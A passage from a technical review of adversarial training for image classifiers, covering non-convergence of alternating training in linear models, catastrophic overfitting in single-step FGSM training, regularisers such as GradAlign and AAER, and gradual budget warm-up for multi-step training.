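Balcan and colleagues proved that the weight on a non-robust feature cannot keep its sign from one round to the next. If the weight is positive, the attack shifts the feature's average in each class across zero, and the best response to the shifted data is a weight that is zero or negative. In the gradient version above, the weight takes several updates to fall past zero, whereas with full best responses it can cross zero in every round.

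This alone does not rule out convergence, because the weights could shrink to zero as they flip. Their Theorem 3 excludes that for data in which one feature matches the label with probability p and many weak features each have an average below ε/2. The proof also requires bounded variances and a large enough λ. When the attack shifts a weak feature with average μ by ε, the new average is ε − μ in the wrong direction, which is larger than μ if μ < ε/2. The feature is then more informative than before, but with the opposite meaning, and the classifier keeps learning from it.

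A robust solution still exists. Balcan and colleagues proved that this game has a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. They also proved that every equilibrium gives the same classifier, which puts zero weight on every non-robust feature. In equilibrium, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by exactly μ, so that the feature's average is zero and the classifier learns nothing from it. Nothing in alternating play leads to this shift, because the attacker's best move against any nonzero weight is the full shift of ε, and against a zero weight all shifts are equally good.

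Their experiments compared this procedure with what they call optimal adversarial training, which expresses the worst-case perturbation as a formula in the weights and minimises the resulting loss directly. On synthetic data with about 2,000 weak features, μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, alternating training reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The direct method reached 70% on both, which is how often the one robust feature matched the label.

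They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 64/255. Both methods took five gradient steps per round. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 20% with alternating training and about 80% with the direct method. The weights kept changing by about 0.3 per round under alternating training, almost three times as much as under the direct method.

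The number of gradient steps explains much of the gap. With one step per round, the two methods had similar robust accuracy, which Balcan and colleagues found surprising. A second step cut the alternating method's robust accuracy by 10%, and a third brought the total drop to almost 20%. For a linear model, the similarity at one step is expected, because the gradient of the worst-case loss is the same as the gradient with the worst perturbation held fixed. The methods differ only from the second step onwards, when the alternating method is still using a perturbation computed for its earlier weights. In effect, the experiment measures how much stale perturbations reduce robust accuracy. It records weights and accuracy, but not confidence at different perturbation strengths.

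The proof assumes that both sides find their exact best response in every round, and Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in practice. Ordinary adversarial training takes one gradient step per attack, so it is closer to Hayes's model than to theirs.

Training can still find a robust classifier in some cases where some of the weights cycle. Feng and Paudice's convergence proof allows for such oscillations, but it assumes that some linear classifier makes no errors under attack, which is false for Balcan and colleagues' data when p is below 1. Even when the assumption holds, the error in the direction of the weights shrinks slowly, like ln ln t / ln t after t updates, and on some data the adversarial loss rises again infinitely many times.

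### Evidence from deep networks

No published study appears to have measured how true-class confidence varies with perturbation strength in the first epochs of multi-step training. The closest measurements concern stale perturbations later in training, how well attacks converge early in training, and how trained networks respond to perturbations of different sizes.

Later in training, perturbations computed against earlier weights usually remain harmful. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with multi-step attacks and saved the weights from four consecutive epochs. They generated adversarial examples against each of the first three networks and tested them on the fourth. The ratio of error rates on the two networks and the ratio of losses were both above 0.93 in every case. Their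 training method therefore starts each epoch's attack from the previous epoch's perturbation. On CIFAR-10, one attack step per epoch for ten epochs gave as high a loss as a twelve-step attack from scratch.

The opening epochs seem to be different. Zheng and colleagues write that perturbations from early epochs "tend to be useless" later because the weights change drastically, so their method periodically discards the accumulated perturbations. They don't measure this effect. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020) tested a fully trained network on adversarial examples generated from its own weights at earlier epochs. The network classified those from the initial epochs much as it did unaltered images. In the linear formula, this would happen if the weights that had changed sign and those that had kept it roughly cancelled out. For an inverted order, the stale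 perturbation would have to help the network, not merely stop hurting it.

Measurements of attacks early in training provide weak evidence against an inverted order under fresh perturbations. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) tracks FOSC, which is low when an attack has converged well. FOSC was much lower early in training than later, so PGD seems to have found a good maximum easily at that stage. However, FOSC also scales with the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, so a low value could also mean that the loss is almost flat because the network barely responds to its input.

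Finished networks show the normal order, with higher average loss on more heavily perturbed inputs. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) plots average test loss against the size of FGSM and PGD perturbations for networks trained with its methods, and the loss rises steadily. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) finds that average loss rises during a twenty-step PGD attack until it levels off, both for an ordinary network and for two adversarially trained ones. Neither result covers the first few epochs of training.

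An inverted order is therefore less well documented early in multi-step training than in single-step training. In the single-step case, *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) measures accuracy at 20%, 60% and 100% of the full FGSM perturbation, epoch by epoch, and batch by batch around the moment of failure. The same approach would work for multi-step training, using true-class confidence instead of accuracy and testing stale perturbations as well as fresh ones.

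Such an experiment would follow a fixed set of training and held-out images from the first update. At the end of every epoch, and every few updates during the first, it would run PGD against the current weights at a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the perturbation budget. It would also reuse the full-budget perturbations computed one update, ten updates and one epoch earlier, scaled to the same four strengths. Random perturbations of equal size would serve as a control. For each type and strength of perturbation, the experiment would record the network's average confidence in the correct class. When the network's predictions are nearly constant, the differences would be small, perhaps a fraction of a percentage point, so the averages would need to cover several thousand images.

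If the linear mechanism also applies to the network, confidence should rise with perturbation strength for the stale perturbations and fall for the fresh ones. The effect should shrink at lower learning rates and disappear as the network learns features that are robust to the attack. If confidence also rose under the fresh attacks, PGD would have to be failing to find the worst-case perturbation. Rerunning it with more steps and several random starts would test this.

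## Inverted confidence in single-step training, and the regularisers that correct it

An attack that steps over the worst case can make confidence rise with the size of the perturbation, even when the weights stay fixed. FGSM does this when the loss curves sharply between the original image and the edge of the perturbation budget. Computing a new attack corrects an inversion caused by a stale perturbation, but not this one. Several groups have measured this inversion in single-step training, in networks that had already learned to classify images and resist attacks.

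### Stepping over a dip

Take an invented example with two classes. Let t be the fraction of the budget that a perturbation uses along the FGSM direction for one image, and let m be the true class's score minus the other class's score. Suppose that

$$m(t) = 1 - 6t + 7t^2$$

True-class confidence is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, which gives these values:

| t | Margin m | Slope of m | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
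| 0 | 1 | −6 | 0.73 | 0.313 |
| 0.25 | −0.06 | −2.5 | 0.48 | 0.725 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.826 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 4.5 | 0.61 | 0.498 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.88 | 0.127 |

FGSM uses only the slope at t = 0. A straight line with that slope would bring the margin down to −5 at t = 1, the full budget, so FGSM jumps there. But the curve turns upwards before that point, and the perturbed image gets a higher confidence than the original. PGD with steps of 0.25 moves to t = 0.25 and then to t = 0.5, where the slope has changed sign, so it alternates between those two points. The network misclassifies the image at both. Two PGD steps of half the budget would fail, because the second step leads back to the unperturbed image.

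The miss also affects training. The loss changes with the margin at a rate equal to one minus the confidence, which is 0.12 at t = 1 and 0.56 at t = 0.5. Other things being equal, this image counts about a fifth as much in an FGSM update as it would in a PGD update, and the FGSM update is not specifically directed at raising the margin in the dip.

A shorter step would help. Confidence is lower than on the original image at any t between 0 and 6/7 (86% of the budget), and it is lowest at t = 3/7. But the curve varies between images, so no single step length suits them all.

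### What happens when robustness disappears

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM for 30 epochs at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, the model underwent catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks. Its accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5%, so the single-step attack had been almost as effective as the multi-step one.

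They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between two input gradients of the loss, one at the image itself and one at a random point within the budget. If the loss is linear in that region, the cosine is 1 and FGSM finds the exact worst case. The alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

Gradient alignment was 0.85 at the start of training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that it cannot be below 0.5 in a randomly initialised one-layer convolutional network with enough filters and image patches. FGSM therefore works well on a new network, and the curvature that makes it fail must develop during training.

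Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed how that can happen in a tiny network with one convolutional layer of four filters, which failed in the same way at ε = 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise, and it and the weights after it then grew much larger than the rest. Setting the filter to zero brought the alignment back from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the failure to particular filters.

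Gradient alignment can show that the loss has become nonlinear, but not that confidence is higher at the full FGSM step than at shorter ones. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli gave more direct evidence of this in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They trained a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255, and it lost its robustness at around epoch 13 of 200. In epochs 12 and 13, longer FGSM perturbations still reduced test accuracy more. In epochs 14 and 15, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full perturbation length and rose as the perturbation grew beyond that. They measured accuracy rather than confidence, but accuracy can only recover if the correct class becomes the top prediction again on many images.

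They then restarted the run from epoch 12 and tested it batch by batch, with 196 batches to an epoch:

- Up to batch 140, the network was robust and the order was normal.
- Between batches 140 and 392, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell to zero. Accuracy under FGSM perturbations of every length rose, to almost the same value for all of them, so the FGSM direction had become harmless.
- After batch 392, accuracy at 20% of the FGSM length began to fall, and the order inverted.

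In this run, the average order inverted only after the network had lost its robustness. The invented curve describes how such a network ends up, but it can't by itself explain why the failure began.

Not every case of catastrophic overfitting ends in an inverted order. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained a network with one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the decision boundary and steps just past it. The network began to lose robustness at epoch 36 and had none by about epoch 65, but longer perturbations remained more damaging than shorter ones throughout. The attack's estimates of the distance shrank until its perturbations were too small to be useful for training.

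The time of failure depends on the learning rate schedule, the budget and the attack. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports failure at around epoch 30 of 200 with plain FGSM, and at around epoch 180 when each attack started from a random point within the budget. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Gui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports it at epoch 91 with a random start. The earliest failure, counted in epochs, occurred in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's training on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. At ε = 6/255 with a random start, both PGD accuracy and gradient alignment dropped after three epochs. Even this network had gained some robustness before it failed, unlike one that stays near a constant prediction from the start.

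### Whether long perturbations are to blame

A random start delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that, with a step of 1.25ε, it raised the largest ε at which FGSM training works on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. They argued that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, not because it is random. Clipping each pixel change to the budget after the random start and the step makes the perturbation shorter on average, which keeps it closer to the region where the linear approximation holds.

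They tested this by dropping the random start and reducing the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255. With training stopped before any failure, this gave a robust accuracy of 45.35%, compared with 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with the full step.

Other results show that perturbation length can't be the whole explanation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with a form of PGD that moves every pixel by the full ε, so its perturbations are as long as FGSM's. It reached 50.64%, no worse than ordinary PGD's 50.48%. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli kept the random start but stopped clipping the perturbation to the budget, which makes it longer. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, and training worked at budgets of up to 11/255. Long perturbations seem to do no harm if they still raise the loss.

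### When the perturbation gives the label away

FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. Mądry and colleagues used the term "label leaking" for this effect in their FGSM-trained networks. In a linear classifier with two classes, for example, the worst-case perturbation is one fixed pattern for images with y = +1 and the exact opposite pattern for images with y = −1, so anyone who knows the weights can read the label off the perturbation. The linear classifier can't exploit this, because the pattern always lowers the margin for its current weights, but a network with non-linear layers could learn to detect the pattern and use it to predict the label.

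The clearest sign of leaking is higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* reports this for a WideResNet-28-10 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, which scored 94.04% on clean images, 98.54% on images perturbed by FGSM, and 0.01% under PGD. Its accuracy was only 78.70% and 86.90% on FGSM perturbations generated with two other networks. Those perturbations also depended on the correct labels, so the trained network seems to have learned to recognise patterns specific to its own gradients rather than FGSM perturbations in general.

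Gui and colleagues found the same effect in individual images. They sorted the training images by whether the network classified them correctly before and after the attack. Once catastrophic overfitting set in, the attack moved most of the misclassified clean images into their true class. They call this label flipping. Repeating the count with an attack computed from the network's predicted label, which could not leak the true label, would show how much of the flipping comes from leaking and how much from a decision boundary that has become irregular.

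### Abnormal examples and a vicious circle

The far end of the invented curve is what Lin, Yu and Liu (2024) call an abnormal adversarial example in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*. The attack is meant to raise the loss on the image, but here it lowers the loss from 0.313 to 0.127, so confidence in the true class rises. Their definition compares the loss at the random starting point with the loss after the FGSM step.

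They counted these abnormal examples while training a PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255. A few existed before robustness collapsed. Their number was 19 times as high at epoch 9, when the collapse occurred, and about 66 times as high at epoch 10. Within epoch 9, robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero in 18 weight updates, while the count of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70.

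Lin and colleagues propose that a vicious circle causes the collapse. A slightly distorted decision boundary produces a few abnormal examples, and training on them distorts the boundary further, which produces more of them. Two observations support this. Attacks began to change the network's outputs sharply on the abnormal examples one epoch before they did so on the normal ones, and the collapse came later when Lin and colleagues left abnormal examples out of the training.

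It still happened, though, so training on abnormal examples speeds up the distortion but isn't its only source. An experiment by Gui and colleagues also suggests that leaving out the troublesome examples is not enough. Attacking only the images that the network already misclassified made training unstable and lowered robust accuracy, but attacking only the correctly classified images gave lower robust accuracy than attacking all of them.

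The circle could still be consistent with Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's timeline, in which the inverted order appeared only after robustness was lost. They averaged accuracy over test images, while Lin and colleagues counted individual training examples at twice the perturbation budget. A few inverted examples could start the process without affecting the average. Settling the question would require taking both measurements on the same run.

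### The loss ratio as a warning sign

A cheap way to watch for trouble comes from Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*. They divide the average loss on attacked images by the average loss on the same images without the attack:

$$R_\varepsilon = \frac{\text{loss on attacked images}}{\text{loss on clean images}}$$

The ratio is above 1 when the attack works, exactly 1 when the network gives every image the same output, and below 1 when the attack raises confidence on average. For the single image in the invented example, the ratio is 0.41 with FGSM and 2.64 with four steps of PGD.

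Vivek and Babu trained a small convolutional network on MNIST. Under single-step training, the ratio rose at first, then fell quickly, and was below 1 after about 2,000 weight updates. Under multi-step training, it rose and then levelled off. They also measured the loss on validation images attacked using a separate, ordinarily trained network. This loss began to rise when the ratio began to fall, so the ratio's peak is an earlier warning than its fall below 1.

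They place the failure in the "initial stages" of training, whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion say it happens only at later stages. This is mostly a difference in wording, because a network learns a great deal on MNIST in 2,000 updates, and a ratio that has climbed well above 1 shows that the output already depended on the image.

The ratio can miss failures for two reasons. It is an average, so many normal examples can mask a few abnormal ones. It also depends only on the training attack. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's DeepFool run, where the perturbations shrank, the ratio would probably drift down towards 1 without ever passing below it. Comparing the FGSM loss with the loss under a few steps of PGD would catch both kinds of failure, but it requires occasionally running a stronger attack.

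Vivek and Babu treated the failure as a form of overfitting and used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. They applied it after every non-linear layer, starting with a high dropout probability and steadily reducing it. When the probability was fixed instead, robustness on MNIST was best at 0.4. Applying dropout only after the fully connected layers, as is usual, helped much less.

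### Keeping the gradient straight

The remaining remedies add a penalty to the FGSM loss. Some penalise the inverted order directly, by comparing the loss before and after an attack or at two perturbation sizes. Others make the loss or the output smoother around each image, so that a single step no longer overshoots.

GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, is of the smoothing kind. It penalises low gradient alignment:

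$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\big]$$

Here η is a random perturbation within the budget. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way, whatever their size, so it discourages changes in the gradient's direction but still allows a steep loss. GradAlign suppresses changes like the one on the invented curve, where the slope goes from −6 to 8, though it tests random points rather than points along the FGSM line.

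Training with the penalty takes about three times as long as with FGSM alone, because the penalty already contains a gradient and the program has to differentiate it again to update the weights.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that GradAlign prevented the failure on CIFAR-10 at every budget up to 16/255, and at 24/255 and 32/255. It also helped two-step PGD, which can fail in the same way at large budgets. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not fail at 2/255 or 4/255, so GradAlign had no failure to prevent.

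Estimates of GradAlign's robustness differ widely. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues measured 47.77% under a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten random restarts, while Xie and colleagues measured 32.50% under a similar attack. Both used the same type of network, but Lin and colleagues trained for 30 epochs and Xie and colleagues for 200, which probably accounts for much of the gap. When Lin and colleagues trained four other single-step methods for 200 epochs, FGSM with a random start collapsed to 0%. The other three kept most of their robustness but scored about ten or eleven points lower than after 30 epochs, with one falling from 47.91% to 36.98%. This smaller loss looks like robust overfitting, a separate problem that GradAlign doesn't address. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also noticed it, but described the loss of robustness beyond 30 epochs as slight.

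### Penalising abnormal examples

Abnormal adversarial examples regularisation, AAER, is Lin and colleagues' own remedy. Suppose that n of the m examples in a batch are abnormal. Let F be the average amount by which the attack lowers the loss on these n examples. Let $D_a$ be the average squared change that the attack causes in the network's raw output scores on them, and $D_n$ the same average for the normal examples. The penalty is

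$$\lambda_1\frac{n}{m}\,\Big(\lambda_2 F + \lambda_3 \max(D_a - D_n,\, 0)\Big)$$

The F term targets the inverted order directly, since it is positive only where the attack has raised confidence. The D term limits how sharply the output changes on abnormal examples, relative to normal ones. Computing these quantities from the network's outputs requires no further attack or second differentiation. Epoch time rose by 1.8%, from 11.0 to 11.2 seconds, compared with 36.1 seconds for GradAlign.

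Lin and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255:

| Parts of the penalty in use | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Share n/m only | 75.14% | 0.00% |
| F only | 77.22% | 0.00% |
| D term only | 13.61% | 9.77% |
| Share and F | 76.19% | 0.00% |
| Share and D term | 56.65% | 23.29% |
| F and D term | 16.68% | 12.56% |
| All three | 64.56% | 23.87% |

The share has no effect on training by itself, because it is based on a count, which changes only in jumps and so provides no gradient. More surprisingly, F alone also fails. Penalising the inverted order directly did not stop the collapse, but limiting the change in output did.

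The two runs with the D term but without the share came close to a different failure, in which the network gives the same output for every input. Their clean accuracies were 13.61% and 16.68%, not far above the 10% that a constant prediction would get. A constant output does not change under attack, so this penalty is zero. Multiplying by n/m probably helps because it makes the penalty almost zero when abnormal examples are rare, so the network can still learn.

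Lin and colleagues tuned AAER's λ₂ and λ₃ separately for each budget and dataset. At 16/255, the failure occurred with λ₃ = 2.25 but not with λ₃ = 3.25, and larger values reduced clean accuracy. A user with a new dataset would have to find the working range by trial, which uses some of the time the method saves.

### Making FGSM and PGD outputs agree

Another remedy gives the network a glimpse of the dip. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* and Xie and colleagues arrived at almost the same method. For one image in each batch, the program runs a multi-step attack as well as FGSM, and the penalty is the distance between the network's raw output scores on the two perturbed versions:

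$$\lambda\,\big\|\,g(x_{\text{FGSM}}) - g(x_{\text{PGD}})\,\big\|$$

The earlier version squares the distance, and its multi-step attack has no random start. All other images in the batch get only the FGSM attack.

On the invented curve, FGSM ends at the far end, with a margin of 2, and four-step PGD ends in the dip, at −0.25. The network can close this gap by lowering the margin at the far end or raising it in the dip. Raising the dip should be easier, because the classification loss on the FGSM image works against lowering the far end. The penalty does not measure whether confidence is higher at the larger perturbation, so it corrects an inverted order only indirectly.

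One multi-step example per batch is enough only because of the penalty, which matches the network's output on that example to its output on the FGSM one. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* reports that an MNIST network trained with the extra example but without the penalty had 0.97% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, compared with 88.76% with the penalty. Without the penalty, at least 40% of each batch had to be multi-step examples before the network became clearly more robust.

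Xie and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a three-step attack for the extra example. Their network reached 47.19% accuracy under the 50-step PGD attack, close to the 47.99% of a network trained on seven-step PGD throughout. Training took 212 minutes, compared with 493 for seven-step PGD and 119 for plain FGSM.

A variant in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* avoids the multi-step attack by comparing the network's outputs on FGSM examples made with and without a random start. The less smooth the loss, the more these outputs should differ. This needs two single-step attacks per image. On CIFAR-10, the variant reached 49.07% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 46.81% for the version that uses a multi-step example and 47.92% for PGD training.

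How well a regulariser works depends heavily on which outputs it compares. Lin and colleagues tried single-step versions of TRADES and adversarial logit pairing, which match the outputs for clean and perturbed images and are usually used with multi-step attacks. With a random start, all four settings they tried had less than 1% robust accuracy at 12/255. The invented curve illustrates a possible reason. Its margin is 1 at the clean image and 2 at the FGSM image, and a penalty can make those two margins equal without changing the dip between them.

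### Requiring the loss to rise with the perturbation

The most direct attack on the inverted order is the third penalty in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*. It takes the average losses on a small and a large FGSM perturbation, $L_{\text{low}}$ and $L_{\text{high}}$, and requires the large one to do clearly more damage:

$$L_{\text{high}} + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; L_{\text{low}} - \tau L_{\text{high}}\big)$$

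On CIFAR-10, λ was 1 and τ was 0.6, so the penalty is zero only if the loss at the small perturbation is at most 60% of the loss at the large one. If a whole batch followed the invented curve, with the small perturbation at t = 0.5, the penalty would be 0.826 − 0.6 × 0.127 = 0.75, about six times the classification loss.

When the penalty is active, the expression simplifies to $L_{\text{low}} + 0.4\,L_{\text{high}}$. Training then puts most of its weight on the small perturbation, where an inverted network is vulnerable, and returns to the large one when the order is normal again. This switching seems essential. On MNIST, training on both perturbation sizes throughout gave 0.63% accuracy under 100-step PGD, while the penalty gave 82.88%.

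In principle, this penalty discourages constant prediction as well as an inverted order. If a model assigns equal probability to all ten classes for every input, both losses are 2.303, so the penalty adds 0.4 × 2.303, or 0.92. AAER and the output-matching penalties are all zero in that case. However, the penalty's experiments used single-step training that was in no danger of constant prediction.

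The penalty also takes little compute. FGSM moves pixels in the same direction at both sizes, so one gradient per image is enough to build both perturbations. But it gave the weakest results of the three penalties in the paper. On CIFAR-10 it reached 40.13% accuracy under 20-step PGD, nine points below the version that compares two kinds of FGSM. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet it reached 27.67%, compared with about 30.5% for the other two. This may be because the rule is too strict, since it would penalise even a very robust network whose loss barely changed under attack.

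Another method that reacts to the inverted order did no better. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe it as trying several fractions of the FGSM perturbation and training on the smallest one that fools the network. Lin and colleagues list its accuracy under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10 as 33.01% at 8/255 and 1.88% at 16/255. These results, and the failure of AAER's F term when used alone, suggest that the inverted order is a symptom and that the most effective remedies reduce the curvature behind it.

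### How the remedies hold up under stronger attacks

Accuracy under PGD can overstate a network's robustness when its gradients are misleading, and single-step training is known to produce such gradients. AutoAttack, a standard test since 2020, is more reliable. It combines three attacks that use gradients with one that needs only the network's outputs. Lin and colleagues ran both tests on a PreAct-ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. Each cell below gives accuracy under 50-step PGD, then accuracy under AutoAttack, both in per cent.

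| Training method | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 46.0 / 43.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 |
| The same with AAER | 46.1 / 43.2 | 23.9 / 17.0 | 10.6 / 5.4 | 11.2 |
| GradAlign | 47.8 / 44.8 | 27.9 / 19.6 | 11.5 / 7.9 | 36.1 |
| N-FGSM | 47.9 / 44.4 | 27.1 / 19.1 | 8.3 / 6.8 | 11.0 |
| N-FGSM with AAER | 48.3 / 44.8 | 28.2 / 20.2 | 13.0 / 8.5 | 11.2 |
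| Ten-step PGD (20 steps at 32/255) | 50.7 / 47.0 | 29.3 / 22.3 | 16.1 / 11.5 | 59.1 |

N-FGSM starts from random noise of up to twice the budget and doesn't clip the result, much like Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's change. It has no regulariser, yet it avoids the collapse at 8/255 and 16/255 without extra computation. Adding AAER gains about one point at 16/255, which is within the variation between runs. AAER makes a clear difference where the underlying method collapses, as FGSM with an ordinary random start does at 16/255. At 32/255, N-FGSM's results varied so much between runs that some runs probably failed, while the results with AAER stayed close together.

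The regulariser can still help at smaller budgets. With a WideResNet-34, FGSM with a random start lost all its robustness even at 8/255, and adding AAER raised accuracy under PGD to 47.58%. N-FGSM reached 49.72% without the regulariser.

Even the best single-step results remain below those of PGD training. The gap under AutoAttack is about two points at 8/255 and 16/255. The gap can be much wider on SVHN, where N-FGSM with AAER reached 26.87% accuracy under a PGD attack at 12/255, against 37.65% for ten-step PGD training.

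At the largest budget, 32/255, networks that avoid catastrophic overfitting still classify poorly. N-FGSM with AAER had a clean accuracy of 27.08%. Plain FGSM with AAER had a clean accuracy of 18.78% and a robust accuracy of 12.19%, so that network was closer to a constant predictor than to a useful classifier. PGD training reached only 34.70% clean accuracy, so the budget itself causes most of the loss.

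The output-matching methods have been tested less rigorously. Both papers used PGD, including a version with a different loss function, and *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* added attacks from other networks, but neither paper reports results for AutoAttack. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by about three or four points at 8/255 and by seven or eight at 16/255.

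All these remedies date from 2020 to 2024, and their published figures were measured with attacks from 2020 or earlier. The stronger variants of PGD that Al-Najjar and Jelasity used in 2026 could lower those figures further and might reorder methods that are less than a percentage point apart. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's robust accuracies cannot be used to judge the regularisers, because they came from different networks with different training. Smoothing the loss remains in use, and Zhong and colleagues argued in 2025 that single-step training against sparse attacks depends on it.

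## When plain adversarial training fails to converge, and what a gentler start achieves

Training with multi-step attacks prevents most of the failures that single-step training causes, but it can stop a network from learning much. This happens mainly with large perturbation budgets and in narrow networks. Several methods try to prevent it by making the early training examples easier, either with a smaller budget or with an attack that stops early.

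### Where multi-step training has failed

Three studies from 2020 made multi-step training harder until it failed. Liu and colleagues narrowed the network. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, trained with larger budgets on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, did the same on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The failures below all occurred in plain adversarial training, with the budget held constant throughout.

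| Data and network | Budget | What happened | What worked instead | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNets with 4 and 8 or 8 and 16 channels | 0.4 | Training failed to converge | Raising the budget gradually | Liu and colleagues |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | Above about 0.35 | Training loss stopped falling | Starting from weights trained at a smaller budget, or raising the budget gradually | Shaeiri and colleagues |
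| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Above about 16/255 | Training loss stopped falling | Starting from weights trained at 8/255 | Shaeiri and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Above 0.06 (about 15/255) | Robust accuracy dropped sharply | Stopping the attack early | Zhang and colleagues |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | Above 0.03 (about 8/255) | Robust accuracy dropped sharply | Stopping the attack early | Zhang and colleagues |

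These failures may not all be the same. Liu and colleagues write that some of their failed runs ended in a constant classifier. A training loss that stays high, or a sharp drop in test accuracy, is consistent with constant prediction but does not prove it. Zhang and colleagues also tested their networks at fixed budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN, so their accuracy dropped under weaker attacks than those used in training.

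The SVHN threshold is about half the CIFAR-10 one, although both experiments used the same type of network. Several of the failures at ordinary budgets mentioned at the start of this report also occurred on SVHN.

MNIST allows much larger budgets because its pixels are nearly all black or white. Shaeiri and colleagues proved that, for a simple model of images with only black and white pixels, a budget below 0.5 does not lower the best classifier's accuracy, because the classifier can round every perturbed pixel back to its original value. Real digits contain some grey, but the result suggests that a robust classifier should exist at 0.4, so training must have failed to find one for some other reason.

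### Starting from weights that are already robust

Shaeiri and colleagues trained a network at a smaller perturbation budget, then continued training it at a larger one. On MNIST, they trained for 30 epochs at 0.3 and then 5 at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 150 epochs at 8/255 and then 5 at 16/255 or 32/255. The training loss, which had barely fallen when they trained at the larger budget from random weights, fell within those five epochs.

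The MNIST network classified 98% of clean images correctly, and 90% under a 200-step PGD attack at 0.4. A network trained only at 0.3 scored 15% under the same attack. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller and cost more clean accuracy:

| Training budget | Clean images | PGD at 8/255 | PGD at 16/255 | PGD at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
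| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

The run from random weights and the run from robust weights used the same network, data and final budget, so any weights that one run reached were also available to the other. Since the second run reached a much lower loss, the first run's loss must have stayed high because of its random start, not because the network lacked capacity or the task was impossible. This argument is strongest for MNIST at 0.4. It is weaker for CIFAR-10 at 32/255, where the run from robust weights reached only 16% robust accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

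Initialising the network with weights from ordinary training did not help. It already classified clean images well, but adversarial training at a large perturbation budget still failed, so the network seems to need features that survive at least a mild attack.

A low training loss could also mean that the attack had become too weak. Shaeiri and colleagues found this problem when they trained on MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.5, starting from weights trained at 0.3. The network scored 80% under the PGD attack used in training, which should be impossible, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn every image the same mid-grey. PGD with more, smaller steps cut the accuracy to 30%, and a version that used the gradient itself instead of its sign cut it to between 14% and 20%.

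At a perturbation budget of 0.5, training with a finer attack of 200 steps raised the final training loss from 0.6 to 1.2. With ten equally common classes, the true worst-case loss at this budget is at least about 2.303, so the finer attack was still missing the worst perturbations. At a budget of 0.4, the same stronger attacks barely changed the network's accuracy, which makes that result more credible.

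To see why the random start fails, Shaeiri and colleagues measured the loss along the straight line from a network's starting weights to its final ones. From random weights, the curve was convex at small budgets but not at large ones. From robust weights, it was close to convex even at a large budget. This is consistent with a barrier between random weights and good ones, although training does not have to follow a straight line.

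### Raising the budget gradually

Budget warm-up does the same job within a single training run. Liu and colleagues' linear schedule sets the budget at epoch d of a period of D epochs to

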